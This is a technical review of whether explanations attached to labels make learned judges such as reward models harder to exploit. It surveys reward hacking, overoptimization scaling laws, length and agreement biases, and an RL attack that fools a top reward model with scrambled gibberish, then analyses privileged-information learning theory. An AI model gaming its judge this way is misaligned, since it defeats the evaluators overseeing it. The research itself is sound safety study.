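# Do explanations attached to labels make learned judges harder to exploit?

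## What is a learned judge, how is it exploited, and what could an explanation add?

A learned judge is a model trained on labelled examples to score, classify or compare outputs. Reward models, which score the responses of language models, are the most studied kind. Safety classifiers, which sort text into acceptable and harmful, are another. Developers use judges when no simple rule can check an output and people are too slow or too expensive to read every one. The judge's scores determine which outputs of a second model, the policy, reach a user, or which outputs further training makes more likely.

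A judge only approximates the people or rules behind its labels, and selecting or training a policy for high scores tends to find cases where the approximation fails. Researchers call it reward hacking when the resulting outputs score well but are not good. In a familiar example, annotators often choose the longer of two answers because it is more complete, so the reward model learns to reward length itself and the policy learns to pad its answers. One proposed remedy is to train the judge on the reasons for the labels as well as the labels themselves. An annotator who chose the longer answer could explain that it contains the correct calculation and that its last two paragraphs add nothing.

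### Training a judge from labels

Labels come as ratings, as right-or-wrong marks or as comparisons. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, give the standard loss for each, the loss being the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With ratings it is the squared difference between the judge's score and the annotator's. With right-or-wrong marks the judge trains as an ordinary two-class classifier. With comparisons the loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, it turns the judge's scores r into a probability:

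P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)]

Equal scores give one half. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points 95 per cent. The training loss for one labelled pair, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it, is

loss = log(1 + exp[r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)])

which shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. A judge of this sort is a scalar reward model: it outputs one number and no text. Generative reward models, by contrast, give their judgment in words.

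The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, and the label records only which response won. Suppose a toy judge computes its score as a × correctness + b × length, and that every training pair has one correct answer and one wrong answer, with the correct one longer by one unit. The score difference is then a + b in every pair. A judge that scores only correctness (a = 2, b = 0) therefore fits the labels as well as one that scores only length (a = 0, b = 2), and no number of additional pairs of the same kind would distinguish them. Length here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes an output good.

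Real data are less tidy, and the pairs in which a short answer wins put some limit on b. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion for preference data in general: many reward functions explain the same comparisons, whatever the sample size, and a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reducing human judgment to a single score as lossy compression. Truthfulness, tone and safety are combined into one number, so quite different behaviours can get the same score.

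### Two forms of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches or trains for outputs that the judge scores highly. The simplest form is best-of-N. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the highest. No model weights change. The usual measure of the pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here between the responses the system keeps and those the policy would ordinarily produce:

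KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula depends only on how the responses are ranked, so it is the same for any judge that produces no ties. When the policy's responses are ordered by score, each has a quantile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ordinary sampling has density 1 at every u. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 responses must all fall below it. The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under the best-of-N density, which is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. It is 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for two samples, 1.8 for 16, 5.9 for a thousand and only 10 for sixty thousand.

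Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Over many rounds, the policy writes responses, the judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage. In the ideal solution, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(score/λ). For the toy judge that counts words, with b = 2 and λ = 0.5, one extra unit of length multiplies a response's odds by about 55, even if it adds nothing useful.

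### Overoptimization

At first, pressure on a judge usually improves the outputs. Overoptimization is the stage at which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurements that later work builds on. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold evaluator, a reference judge whose scores stand in for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller judges, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against the smaller judges, and followed the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

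best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the judge. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Beyond that point, best-of-N does worse than picking a response at random. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger judges and more labels gave better gold scores, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and his co-authors thought this result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence cannot be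 used to compare optimization pressure across the two methods.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to responses that leave the range of the training data. In their example, longer answers are better within that range, so the judge keeps rewarding length past the point where more words help. They had seen policies in related experiments produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Random error in the scores does not explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting on it raises quality by less than the score suggests, but still raises it.

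Newer models show the same dependence on the judge's data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold evaluator of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score for any N up to 8,192 grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, which rises by only about 40 per cent over that 500-fold increase in M. Their theorem bounds the achievable gain by a constant times the square root of the divergence budget or of (roughly) log M, whichever is smaller.

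The theorem assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, so a label carries no information about responses outside the data. The upper bound would be the same if annotators gave exact scores instead of comparisons, so more detail about the labelled responses does not help in this model. An explanation could improve on the bound only by breaking this assumption and giving information about responses nobody labelled, as the remark that padding earns no credit does.

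### Current reward models are still exploitable

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the public rankings. For each school mathematics question, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordy version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A judge without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is wordy. The oldest model was close to chance on the ordinary answers and strongly favoured the wordy ones. The makers of several newer models had curated the data to remove this bias but reversed it instead, so these models sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The judges also marked down hedged answers. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question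 that the judges otherwise got right, the judges endorsed it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

Removing a known bias from a judge can also shift optimization pressure to its other biases. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy of 3 billion parameters against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The heaviest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Runs without the penalty showed none of this damage, so the penalty caused it. The experiment used one small policy and one judge, with four random seeds per setting, so it shows that such a shift can happen but not how often it does.

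Some failures involve features that nobody thought to control. *RLAR* (2026), which proposes a system for assembling rewards task by task, reports that policies trained against three scalar reward models scored zero on a mathematics benchmark. The policies had begun to present every answer in the format of a different benchmark, which the reward models did not penalise. The zero reflects ignored instructions and is not evidence of bad arithmetic. In the same experiments, policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30 per cent longer than policies trained partly on rule-based rewards.

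Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that reward models track the consistency of a text more than whether the reasoning solves the problem. They altered the input to reward models that score mathematical solutions. In one set-up, best-of-16 selection raised a policy's average accuracy from 64.4 to 66.5 per cent, and still raised it to 66.1 when the question was deleted from the judge's input. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions did more harm. With a weaker policy and a different judge, best-of-8 selection raised accuracy from 24.8 to 35.2 per cent, but only to 32.2 without the question, and mismatched questions lowered it to 24.0, below no selection at all. This second set-up qualifies the conclusion, since the question accounted for almost a third of the gain. A worked solution also tends to restate the figures in the question,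 so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. Still, a judge that scores solutions nearly as well without the question could reward a well-formed solution to a different problem.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme results in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained an attacking language model by reinforcement learning, using only the target judge's scores. A fixed scrambling of the vocabulary replaced each token the attacker produced with another before the judge scored the text, so the search could leave natural language. The target was the reward model ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5 points. Before training, the scrambled text averaged −18 and beat the reference about 1 per cent of the time. After training, it averaged 43.8, and all 800 test responses beat their references,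 though they consisted of repeated code fragments and scraps of several languages. The same attack succeeded against a second judge, built on a different base model, in 93 per cent of cases.

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack with no KL penalty, and a policy held close to ordinary language would be unlikely to produce such text. The attack is evidence that very large errors exist and can be found using scores alone, but it doesn't indicate what ordinary training produces.

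### Accuracy, shift and search

A judge may be called robust because it is accurate on held-out data, because it stays accurate after the data shifts, or because it resists a search for its errors. A judge can have the first two properties and still be easy to exploit by search.

Learned judges are usually evaluated by their accuracy on held-out data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs, drawn from a given distribution, that the judge ranks in the same order as the true reward. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the distribution. In most categories of RewardBench 2, the judge must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The best model scored 84.1. Malik and colleagues found that these scores correlate well with performance in best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, they warn against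 simply choosing the top-scoring judge, because results can be much worse when the judge and policy come from different base models.

Accuracy after a shift is the same measure on data that differ from the training data in topic, difficulty, format or author. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models, especially scalar ones, still lose accuracy under such shifts. Training a policy also causes a shift, because the judge then scores only what the current policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives this as a reason why benchmark accuracy can mislead.

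Resistance to search differs from both because the judge's own errors determine which outputs it is tested on, so the test data are not fixed in advance. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but gets the highest possible score, and the judge ranks everything else perfectly. Its accuracy on random pairs is about 99.8 per cent. But best-of-16 returns a bad response in 1.6 per cent of cases, and best-of-1,000 in 63 per cent.

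The gibberish experiments separate the effect of distribution shift from the effect of search in a single judge. Random token strings are about as far from the training data as text can be, but the top-ranked reward model handled them correctly. They averaged −3.4 points, and none beat its reference answer. The model failed only on strings that a search had selected.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an evaluator cannot determine from any statistic computed on a fixed evaluation set whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or lowered true quality, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set. The proof constructs cases that look identical on the evaluation set and differ only in the policy that is later trained with the judge. Measuring several features of the policy's outputs together after optimization does distinguish the cases. None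 of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included these measurements.

Only experiments that search or train against a judge directly test whether explanations make it harder to exploit. Higher accuracy, with or without distribution shift, is indirect evidence, because a more accurate judge has fewer errors for a search to find, but the search may need only one.

### What an explanation could add

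An explanation, or rationale, can take several forms. An annotator can mark the evidence, such as the line of a solution that contains the deciding calculation, or the first step that goes wrong. They can name features, by rating correctness and concision separately or by stating that length should not count. They can also write a free-text critique, such as "the longer answer is right, but its second half repeats the first". Reward modelling already uses similar methods, including step-by-step labels, scores on several attributes and judges that write critiques. Rationales cost more to collect than bare labels, and they help only if training uses them. The table shows the main ways to do so, applied to a judge that has learned to favour long answers.

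| Route into training | What training does | Applied to the length shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on what the model attends to | Adds a cost when the verdict depends on parts of the input outside the marked evidence | The judge pays a cost when padding changes its score |
| Extra output | Has the judge predict the rationale alongside the verdict | The judge must also point to the step that contains the deciding calculation |
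| Text before the verdict | Has the judge write a critique first and base the verdict on it | The judge notes that the last paragraphs repeat the first, then scores |
| Reward for good reasons | Scores the written reasons as well as the verdict | A right verdict earns less if the stated reason is only that the answer is more detailed |
| Altered training pairs | Uses the rationale to build new labelled examples | A padded copy of the wrong answer enters the data, still labelled as the worse one |

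The attention penalty, the extra output and the altered pairs use the annotator's rationale only during training, which makes it what learning theorists call privileged information. A judge that writes text before its verdict has to produce its own reasons each time, including for outputs that a policy has optimized against it.

In the toy example, any of these routes could settle what the labels left open. A padded wrong answer that still loses shows that length earns nothing by itself, which rules out the judge with a = 0 and b = 2 and leaves the one that tracks correctness. This settles only the weight on length, however. An annotator can exclude a shortcut only after noticing it, and the policy that became overconfident under a length penalty had moved to a feature the penalty did not cover. The gibberish attacks are even harder to exclude this way, because no one comparing two ordinary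 answers would think to write that repeated code fragments deserve no credit. Any protection against them would have to come indirectly, from a judge whose score depends on little besides the evidence that rationales point to.

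## What does theory promise from information seen only in training?

The theory of learning from explanations is older than language-model judges. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed a setting now called learning using privileged information. An ordinary classifier learns from pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. In this setting, it learns from triples (x, x*, y), where x* is additional information about the example, such as a teacher's explanation. Training may use x* in any way, but the trained classifier must predict y from x alone.

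Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a biopsy image x, a pathologist's report x* and a diagnosis y. The finished classifier has to work during surgery, when there is no time to consult a pathologist. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, describes an experiment on telling handwritten fives from eights. An expert wrote a poetic description of each training image, and the researchers turned it into 21 numbers for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness. For a learned judge, x would be a prompt with its responses, x* the annotator's rationale and y the label.

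In theory, information seen only in training can reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy, but it doesn't raise the highest achievable accuracy. In Vapnik and Izmailov's model, the teacher derives the explanation from the input x, so no rule based on explanations can beat the best possible rule based on x.

### Fast and slow learning

Learning theorists track the excess error, the gap between the error of the learned rule and that of the best rule in the class under consideration. The gap depends on the number of examples n and on the flexibility of the class. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the standard bounds are:

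some rule fits every label: excess error ≈ d/n

no rule fits every label: excess error ≈ √(d/n)

For n = 10,000 and d = 1, the gap is 0.0001 at the fast rate and 0.01 at the slow one, a hundredfold difference. For a more flexible class with d = 100, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.1, a tenfold difference. Halving the gap takes twice the data at the fast rate and four times the data at the slow one. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference with 320 examples at the fast rate and 100,000 at the slow one for the same order of accuracy.

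The fast rate is possible when a perfect rule exists, because the learner can eliminate any rule that makes a single mistake. A rule that errs on one example in a thousand has about one chance in 22,000 of fitting 10,000 labels without a mistake. When even the best rule errs on a quarter of the examples, the learner has to compare error rates instead, and random variation in those rates shrinks only with the square root of n. Preference data usually have no perfect rule, because annotators disagree and some labels are wrong.

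### How SVM+ uses the explanation

Vapnik's method for using explanations extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that computes a score w·x + k and takes its sign as the verdict. For labels of +1 and −1, ordinary SVM training solves this problem:

minimize ½|w|² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + k) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each ξᵢ is a slack, the error that training allows on example i. A slack of zero means the example lies on the correct side of the boundary with a full margin. A slack between 0 and 1 means it lies on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and a slack above 1 means the rule misclassifies it. The constant C sets how heavily training penalizes slack.

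Training has one slack per example, so it always has more unknowns than examples. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that this causes the slow rate, and they support the idea with a result about a hypothetical teacher. If the teacher supplied the slacks of the best rule, the learner would know in advance which examples that rule gets wrong and by how much. It could stop trying to fit those examples, and the excess error would fall at the fast rate of 1/n.

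No annotator can supply such numbers. SVM+ therefore estimates them from the explanation, replacing each ξᵢ with a correcting function w*·x*ᵢ + k*:

minimize ½|w|² + (γ/2)|w*|² + C Σ(w*·x*ᵢ + k*)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + k) ≥ 1 − (w*·x*ᵢ + k*) and w*·x*ᵢ + k* ≥ 0

Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, each with 50 numbers for the responses and 21 for the rationale. The ordinary SVM has 10,051 unknowns and SVM+ has 73. Training fits both functions together and then discards w* and k*, so the finished rule uses only x. The constant γ limits how much the correcting function can vary. Gavrilov points out that the method can return to the ordinary SVM solution as γ approaches zero, which amounts to rejecting an unhelpful explanation.

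In a judge trained this way, a rationale such as "a close call, both are correct" would predict a large slack, and "the second answer gets the sum wrong" a small one, so the judge would not distort its scores to fit the close calls. In this method, the explanation only changes how much each label counts. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) cites a proof that an SVM with a suitable weight on each training example can reproduce any SVM+ solution.

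Reweighting cannot remove a shortcut that appears in every training pair. In the toy data where the correct answer is always one unit longer, an SVM gives correctness and length equal weight because that is the smallest pair of weights that fits. Different slacks would only scale both weights by the same factor.

### The conditions for the fast rate

SVM+ has to learn the slacks, so its convergence rate depends on how quickly it learns them. Vapnik and Izmailov's bound has one term of order (d + d*)/n, where d* is the VC dimension of the correcting functions, and a second term for the correcting function's error. In standard situations the second term converges only at the slow rate, √(d*/n). With d = 100, d* = 4 and n = 10,000, the two terms add up to about 0.03, compared with 0.1 without explanations and 0.01 at the full fast rate. Most of this improvement comes from the simplicity of the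 correcting functions.

Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, worked out when the whole procedure reaches 1/n. They studied privileged empirical risk minimization (privileged ERM), a generalization of SVM+ to other kinds of rule. If L is the loss of the decision rule on an example and L* the loss of the correcting function, training minimizes the sum over examples of

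L*/C + max(0, L − L*)

The decision rule pays only where it does worse than the correcting function predicts. The proof of the fast rate needs three main conditions:

- Some correcting function must reproduce the losses of the best decision rule on every example that can occur.
- A correcting function with a lower average loss must be clearly unattainable, in that decision rules exceed its predicted losses by at least some fixed average amount.
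- The joint problem of learning both functions must be easy enough to have a fast rate itself.

If the first condition fails, the bound still shrinks at a rate of 1/n, but the error it approaches may be higher than that of the best decision rule.

Pechyony and Vapnik construct a case in which explanations provably help. Inputs take four values on a line, and rules are simple thresholds. The best rule has an error of 1/4 − 2ε and a very different rule has an error of 1/4 + ε, which are 24.8 and 25.1 per cent when ε = 0.001. After 10,000 labels, the random error in comparing the two is about 0.7 percentage points, so the worse rule looks better about a third of the time. The teacher then chooses explanations for which no correcting function matches the errors of the worse rule. The lowest-error correcting function that the worse rule can satisfy has an error of 50 per cent, while the best rule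 has one with an error of 24.8 per cent. The difference grows from 0.3 points to about 25, which a few examples are enough to detect. For this ε, the advantage in learning rate lasts up to about 55,000 examples, after which the bound for ordinary training also falls at the fast rate.

The construction depends on a teacher who knows which wrong rule is tempting and designs the explanations to expose it. An annotator who writes a sentence about each pair of responses doesn't know this. Vapnik and Izmailov also attribute the fast rate to the teacher's skill in choosing the language of explanation, and they guess that a good teacher can achieve that rate.

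### Generalized distillation

SVM+ applies to one family of classifiers. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, proposed a method that works with any, including neural networks. It builds on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the predictions of another, and has three steps:

1. Train a teacher model to predict the label y from the explanation x*.
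2. Use the teacher to compute a soft label sᵢ for each training example, a probability for each class. Dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities makes the soft labels more or less even.
3. Train a student that sees only x, using the loss (1 − λ)·loss(yᵢ, student) + λ·loss(sᵢ, student).

A soft label of 0.55 for a pair of responses indicates to the student that the verdict was close, much as a large slack would. With λ = 0, the teacher's labels have no effect on the student's training. In this theory, the teacher's advantage is access to the explanation. If the teacher is also a more capable model, the student may improve simply by copying better verdicts.

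The argument for faster learning again depends on assumptions about rates. Lopez-Paz and colleagues assume that the student alone learns at a rate of 1/√n, that the teacher learns at 1/n, and that the student learns from the teacher at 1/n^α, with α above ½. They argue, but do not prove, that α should generally exceed ½ because soft labels carry more information than hard ones.

Their four synthetic experiments are more informative about which explanations help. They used linear classifiers, inputs with 50 features, 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

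| Content of the explanation | Explanation also available in use | Input only | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, where the labels are noisy | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| A noise-free copy of the input | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

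Noise-free inputs did not help significantly, because the student still had to work from noisy ones and could not learn to predict the noise. A fixed list of relevant features helped a lot. The equivalent for a judge would be an annotator who always gives the same few criteria. Evidence that differs from example to example, such as the line where a solution goes wrong, did not help at all. But the student in that experiment was linear and could not have represented the correct rule, so this result may not apply to a neural network that can learn to find the line.

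### Do the gains come from the explanation?

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough critique of this research in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*. They argue that existing theory either assumes that knowledge passes from the explanation to the final rule or proves it only in extreme cases, under conditions that are hard to check. They also reran the main experiments and found other causes for the gains.

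Provodin and colleagues increased the number of training examples in the first synthetic experiment above. The distilled student's accuracy stayed at 95 per cent throughout. The model without explanations rose from 87 per cent at 200 examples to 92 at 500, 94 at 1,000 and 95 at 2,000, where it matched the student. They also revisited an image experiment in which Lopez-Paz and colleagues gave the teacher full-size digits and the student shrunken ones, and stopped training after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues trained for longer, the student's advantage disappeared.

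They also examined TRAM, a neural network with a shared body and two output heads, only one of which receives the privileged information. TRAM did equally well when they replaced that information with zeros, so the gain came from the architecture. They cite an earlier study of SVM+ as a precedent for their doubts. In that study, SVM+ gave the same results as an ordinary SVM when its privileged information was randomly generated features.

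On four real datasets, covering online shopping, heart disease, asteroids and medical records, neither distillation nor TRAM beat a model without privileged information. The information itself was useful. In the shopping data, a model that used customers' clicks when predicting purchases scored 73.2 (on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect ranking is 100), compared with 63.1 for a model without clicks. The distilled student and TRAM both scored 62.9.

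These results rule out the general claim that any informative extra data will improve the final rule, but they are weaker evidence about rationales. A later click is a new fact about the customer, which the original input may not contain. An annotator's rationale for preferring one response usually refers to something in the responses, so a judge could in principle learn to find it. Two of the datasets also had about 260,000 and 900,000 examples, and with that much data a method that only speeds up learning can add little. The controls still matter for any experiment with explanations, which should test whether a judge trained on rationales beats one trained for just as long on meaningless or shuffled rationales, and not only one trained on bare labels.

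Sharoni and Sabato found an error in the proof that Pechyony and Vapnik used to measure the flexibility of the joint problem in privileged ERM. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the VC dimensions of the decision rules (d) and the correcting functions (d*) add up. Sharoni and Sabato construct classes in which d* = d and the joint dimension is 3d instead of 2d. They also prove that the joint dimension is at most about 14(d + d* + 1), so in the setting they study, with right-or-wrong losses, the mistake changes the constants but not the 1/n rate.

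Their second result is more damaging. With right-or-wrong losses and C = 1, privileged ERM uses the explanation to decide which training examples to ignore, but ignoring an example adds as much to the loss as getting it wrong. The explanation therefore cannot reduce the training error, and can help only by making the remaining problem easier to learn. Sharoni and Sabato compare the best available error bounds with and without explanations, and find that explanations can improve the bound only if d* is at most about 2.25 times d. Their sufficient condition for an improvement is stricter, and never holds when some ordinary rule fits all the labels.

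This limit applies to the functions that read the explanation, whatever its length. A function that checks only whether the annotator called the comparison close is very simple, even if the rationale is a page long. A large language model that reads the whole critique is much more complex, and the theory doesn't guarantee that using one brings any improvement. Sharoni and Sabato note that they analyze the worst case for one method. Practical training replaces right-or-wrong losses with smoother ones, and explanations that identify outliers might then make it easier to find a good rule.

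### Newer results

Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, separate two questions that earlier work had run together: how much the information could help, and how much of that help survives when it is gone. PAC-Bayesian theory concerns learners that hold a probability distribution over rules. It bounds their average error using the training loss and the distance that training has moved the distribution from its starting point, the prior. Bokov and colleagues compare a learner that always has the privileged information, even in use, with one that never has it. For each they compute

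Z = average over the prior of exp(−λ × training loss)

where λ sets how strongly the data count. The indicator is the difference ΔZ = log Z(always) − log Z(never). It is positive exactly when the learner with the information has the tighter upper bound, which happens when the information lowers the training loss by more than the added complexity costs. Researchers can estimate it before they train a model.

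Before the always-informed learner can be deployed, its rules must be converted into rules that use only x, for instance by averaging over the explanations that are likely given x. If this conversion raises the average training loss by D, the deployed learner has a tighter bound than the learner that never saw the information whenever ΔZ > λD. A tighter bound does not guarantee a lower error, and Bokov and colleagues give a stricter condition for that.

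In their first experiment, the learner estimated two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the privileged information was each point's cluster. Across different amounts of overlap, ΔZ correlated at 0.91 with the improvement on test data. The second experiment had 50 training points and wrong labels near the class boundary. The privileged information was a noisy measure of each point's distance from the boundary. As they made the measure noisier, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy both fell to zero. The experiments are small, the loss functions fall outside the conditions of the theorems, and the deployment step was trivial because both learners used the same parameters. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much is lost in deployment. The shopping experiment failed at that step, because neither method realized any of the clicks' clear potential.

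Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, report a gain at larger scale, using models that detect outliers in tables of data. Developers pretrain such models on synthetic tables and normally discard the information about which program generated each table. Ding and Akoglu gave the model an encoding of the program during training, while a second component learned to reconstruct the encoding from the table. The reconstructions gradually replaced the original encodings as training continued. This model learned faster and reached a lower loss than one trained without the information. On 57 real datasets, its performance after 650 passes was not significantly different from that of the ordinary model after 920.

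A comparison by Ding and Akoglu partly answers the concern that the gain comes from extra components. When they replaced their specially trained encoder with either of two off-the-shelf language models, one general-purpose and one specialized in code, the benefit vanished. The form of the information therefore mattered, and adding inputs was not enough. Their theorems still assume that a useful teacher exists, the sort of assumption Provodin and colleagues criticize. Also, an annotator's rationale is seldom as complete and exact as a generating program.

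### Average error and the search for errors

All these guarantees concern average error on examples from the same distribution as the training data. Pechyony and Vapnik define risk as this average, and their conditions on the losses apply only to examples with non-zero probability. An optimizer looks for outputs that the judge scores far too highly, however rare they are in the training data.

A lower average error gives some protection against a mild search. Suppose a policy samples from the training distribution, and the judge's only errors are bad responses to which it gives the highest possible score. If such responses make up 1 per cent of the total, best-of-100 sampling returns one 63 per cent of the time. At n = 10,000, the fast rate could cut their share a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent. Reaching the same risk would then take best-of-10,000, which is 4.6 more nats of optimization pressure.

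The protection does not cover a policy whose outputs fall outside the training distribution, as can happen in reinforcement learning. The gibberish that beat every reference answer had practically no chance of appearing in a preference dataset, so misjudging it would add almost nothing to a judge's average error. A judge could meet the fast-rate guarantee and still give such strings its highest scores.

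A judge that relies on a shortcut can satisfy the guarantee even without rare outputs. In the toy data, the judge that scores only length has an average error of zero, the same as the judge that scores only correctness. Some rule fits every label, so learning is already fast and privileged information cannot accelerate it. An explanation could still distinguish the two judges, but only if training uses it to exclude a rule that the labels allow.

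## When does a reason rule out a shortcut that labels leave open?

Film reviews that mention Steven Spielberg tend to be positive because critics like many of his films, so a classifier trained on labelled reviews may learn to count his name as praise. Wang and Culotta (2020) use this example in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* to explain why ordinary testing misses such shortcuts. A test set drawn from the same reviews contains the same correlation, so the shortcut works there too. It causes errors only when the correlation breaks, for instance when Spielberg makes a bad film. In their data, the name of the action star Steven Seagal counted against a film more heavily than the word "failure".

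The toy judge that could score either correctness or length had the same problem, which is called underdetermination. The labels fit several rules that disagree on cases outside the labeled set. A reason can distinguish these rules if it would be different under each of them. It does not have to describe the correct rule in full, as a small example shows.

### A worked example

Suppose each response has a quality q and a shortcut feature s, such as length or a confident tone. The feature does some harm, so the response's true value is q − 0.5s. The judge gives the response a score of q + bs, where b is learned in training. The ideal judge has b = −0.5.

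In the training data, s = q for every response. The true value is then 0.5q and the score is (1 + b)q, so any judge with b above −1 ranks every pair correctly. A judge with b = 3 fits the labels as well as the ideal judge does.

Now suppose a policy writes N responses, with q and s drawn independently from standard normal distributions, and the system keeps the response with the highest score.

1. The score q + bs is also normally distributed, with standard deviation √(1 + b²). The highest of N scores therefore averages m√(1 + b²), where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (1.766 for N = 16 and 2.508 for N = 100).
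2. The covariance of true value and score is 1 − 0.5b, and the variance of the score is 1 + b². On average, each point of score comes with (1 − 0.5b)/(1 + b²) points of true value.
3. Multiplying the two gives the result:

expected true value = (1 − 0.5b)m / √(1 + b²)

| Weight b on the shortcut | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (ideal) | 1.97 | 2.80 |
| 0 (ignores s) | 1.77 | 2.51 |
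| 1 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.40 |

A response picked at random has an average value of 0. With b = 3, selection gives a lower average, and a longer search lowers it further. The average becomes positive when b falls below 2, so any reason that lowers b that far makes selection useful. Even the vague remark that length should count for less than correctness would put b below 1 and ensure an average of at least 0.62 for the best of 16.

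Since s does harm, the ideal judge subtracts points for it. Even the stronger instruction to ignore s altogether therefore loses about a tenth of the attainable value. An inexact reason can still preserve most of that value, provided that it errs in a harmless direction.

The same threshold applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ. If the policy starts from the same normal distribution, the ideal solution raises the average q by 1/λ and the average s by b/λ, so the true value changes by (1 − 0.5b)/λ, which is positive only when b is below 2.

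### Reasons given after a mistake

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, studied a learner that receives a reason each time it makes a mistake. In their example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal, citing a horse it has seen before as a similar animal. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and, unlike the horse, lives in water. This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals.

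The learner keeps a list of rules. Each rule starts from one example and consists of features that an animal must have or lack. After a mistake, the learner either adds the teacher's feature to the rule it used or starts a new rule. Suppose the animals fall into m groups, all members of a group share a label, and any two groups with different labels can be separated by a single feature. The learner then makes at most m² mistakes, because it never has more than one rule per group, no rule needs more than m features, and every mistake adds a feature to some rule. On a dataset of 101 animals with 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes in one run before its rules were correct.

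The bound does not depend on the number of available features, which can be infinite. It also holds for any sequence of examples, even one chosen by an adversary. A policy that searches for a judge's errors is in effect an adversary, so this bound is more relevant to exploitation than the guarantees for SVM+, which concern average error on a fixed distribution. If a person checked every selected output and named a distinguishing feature for each error, the search could succeed at most m² times.

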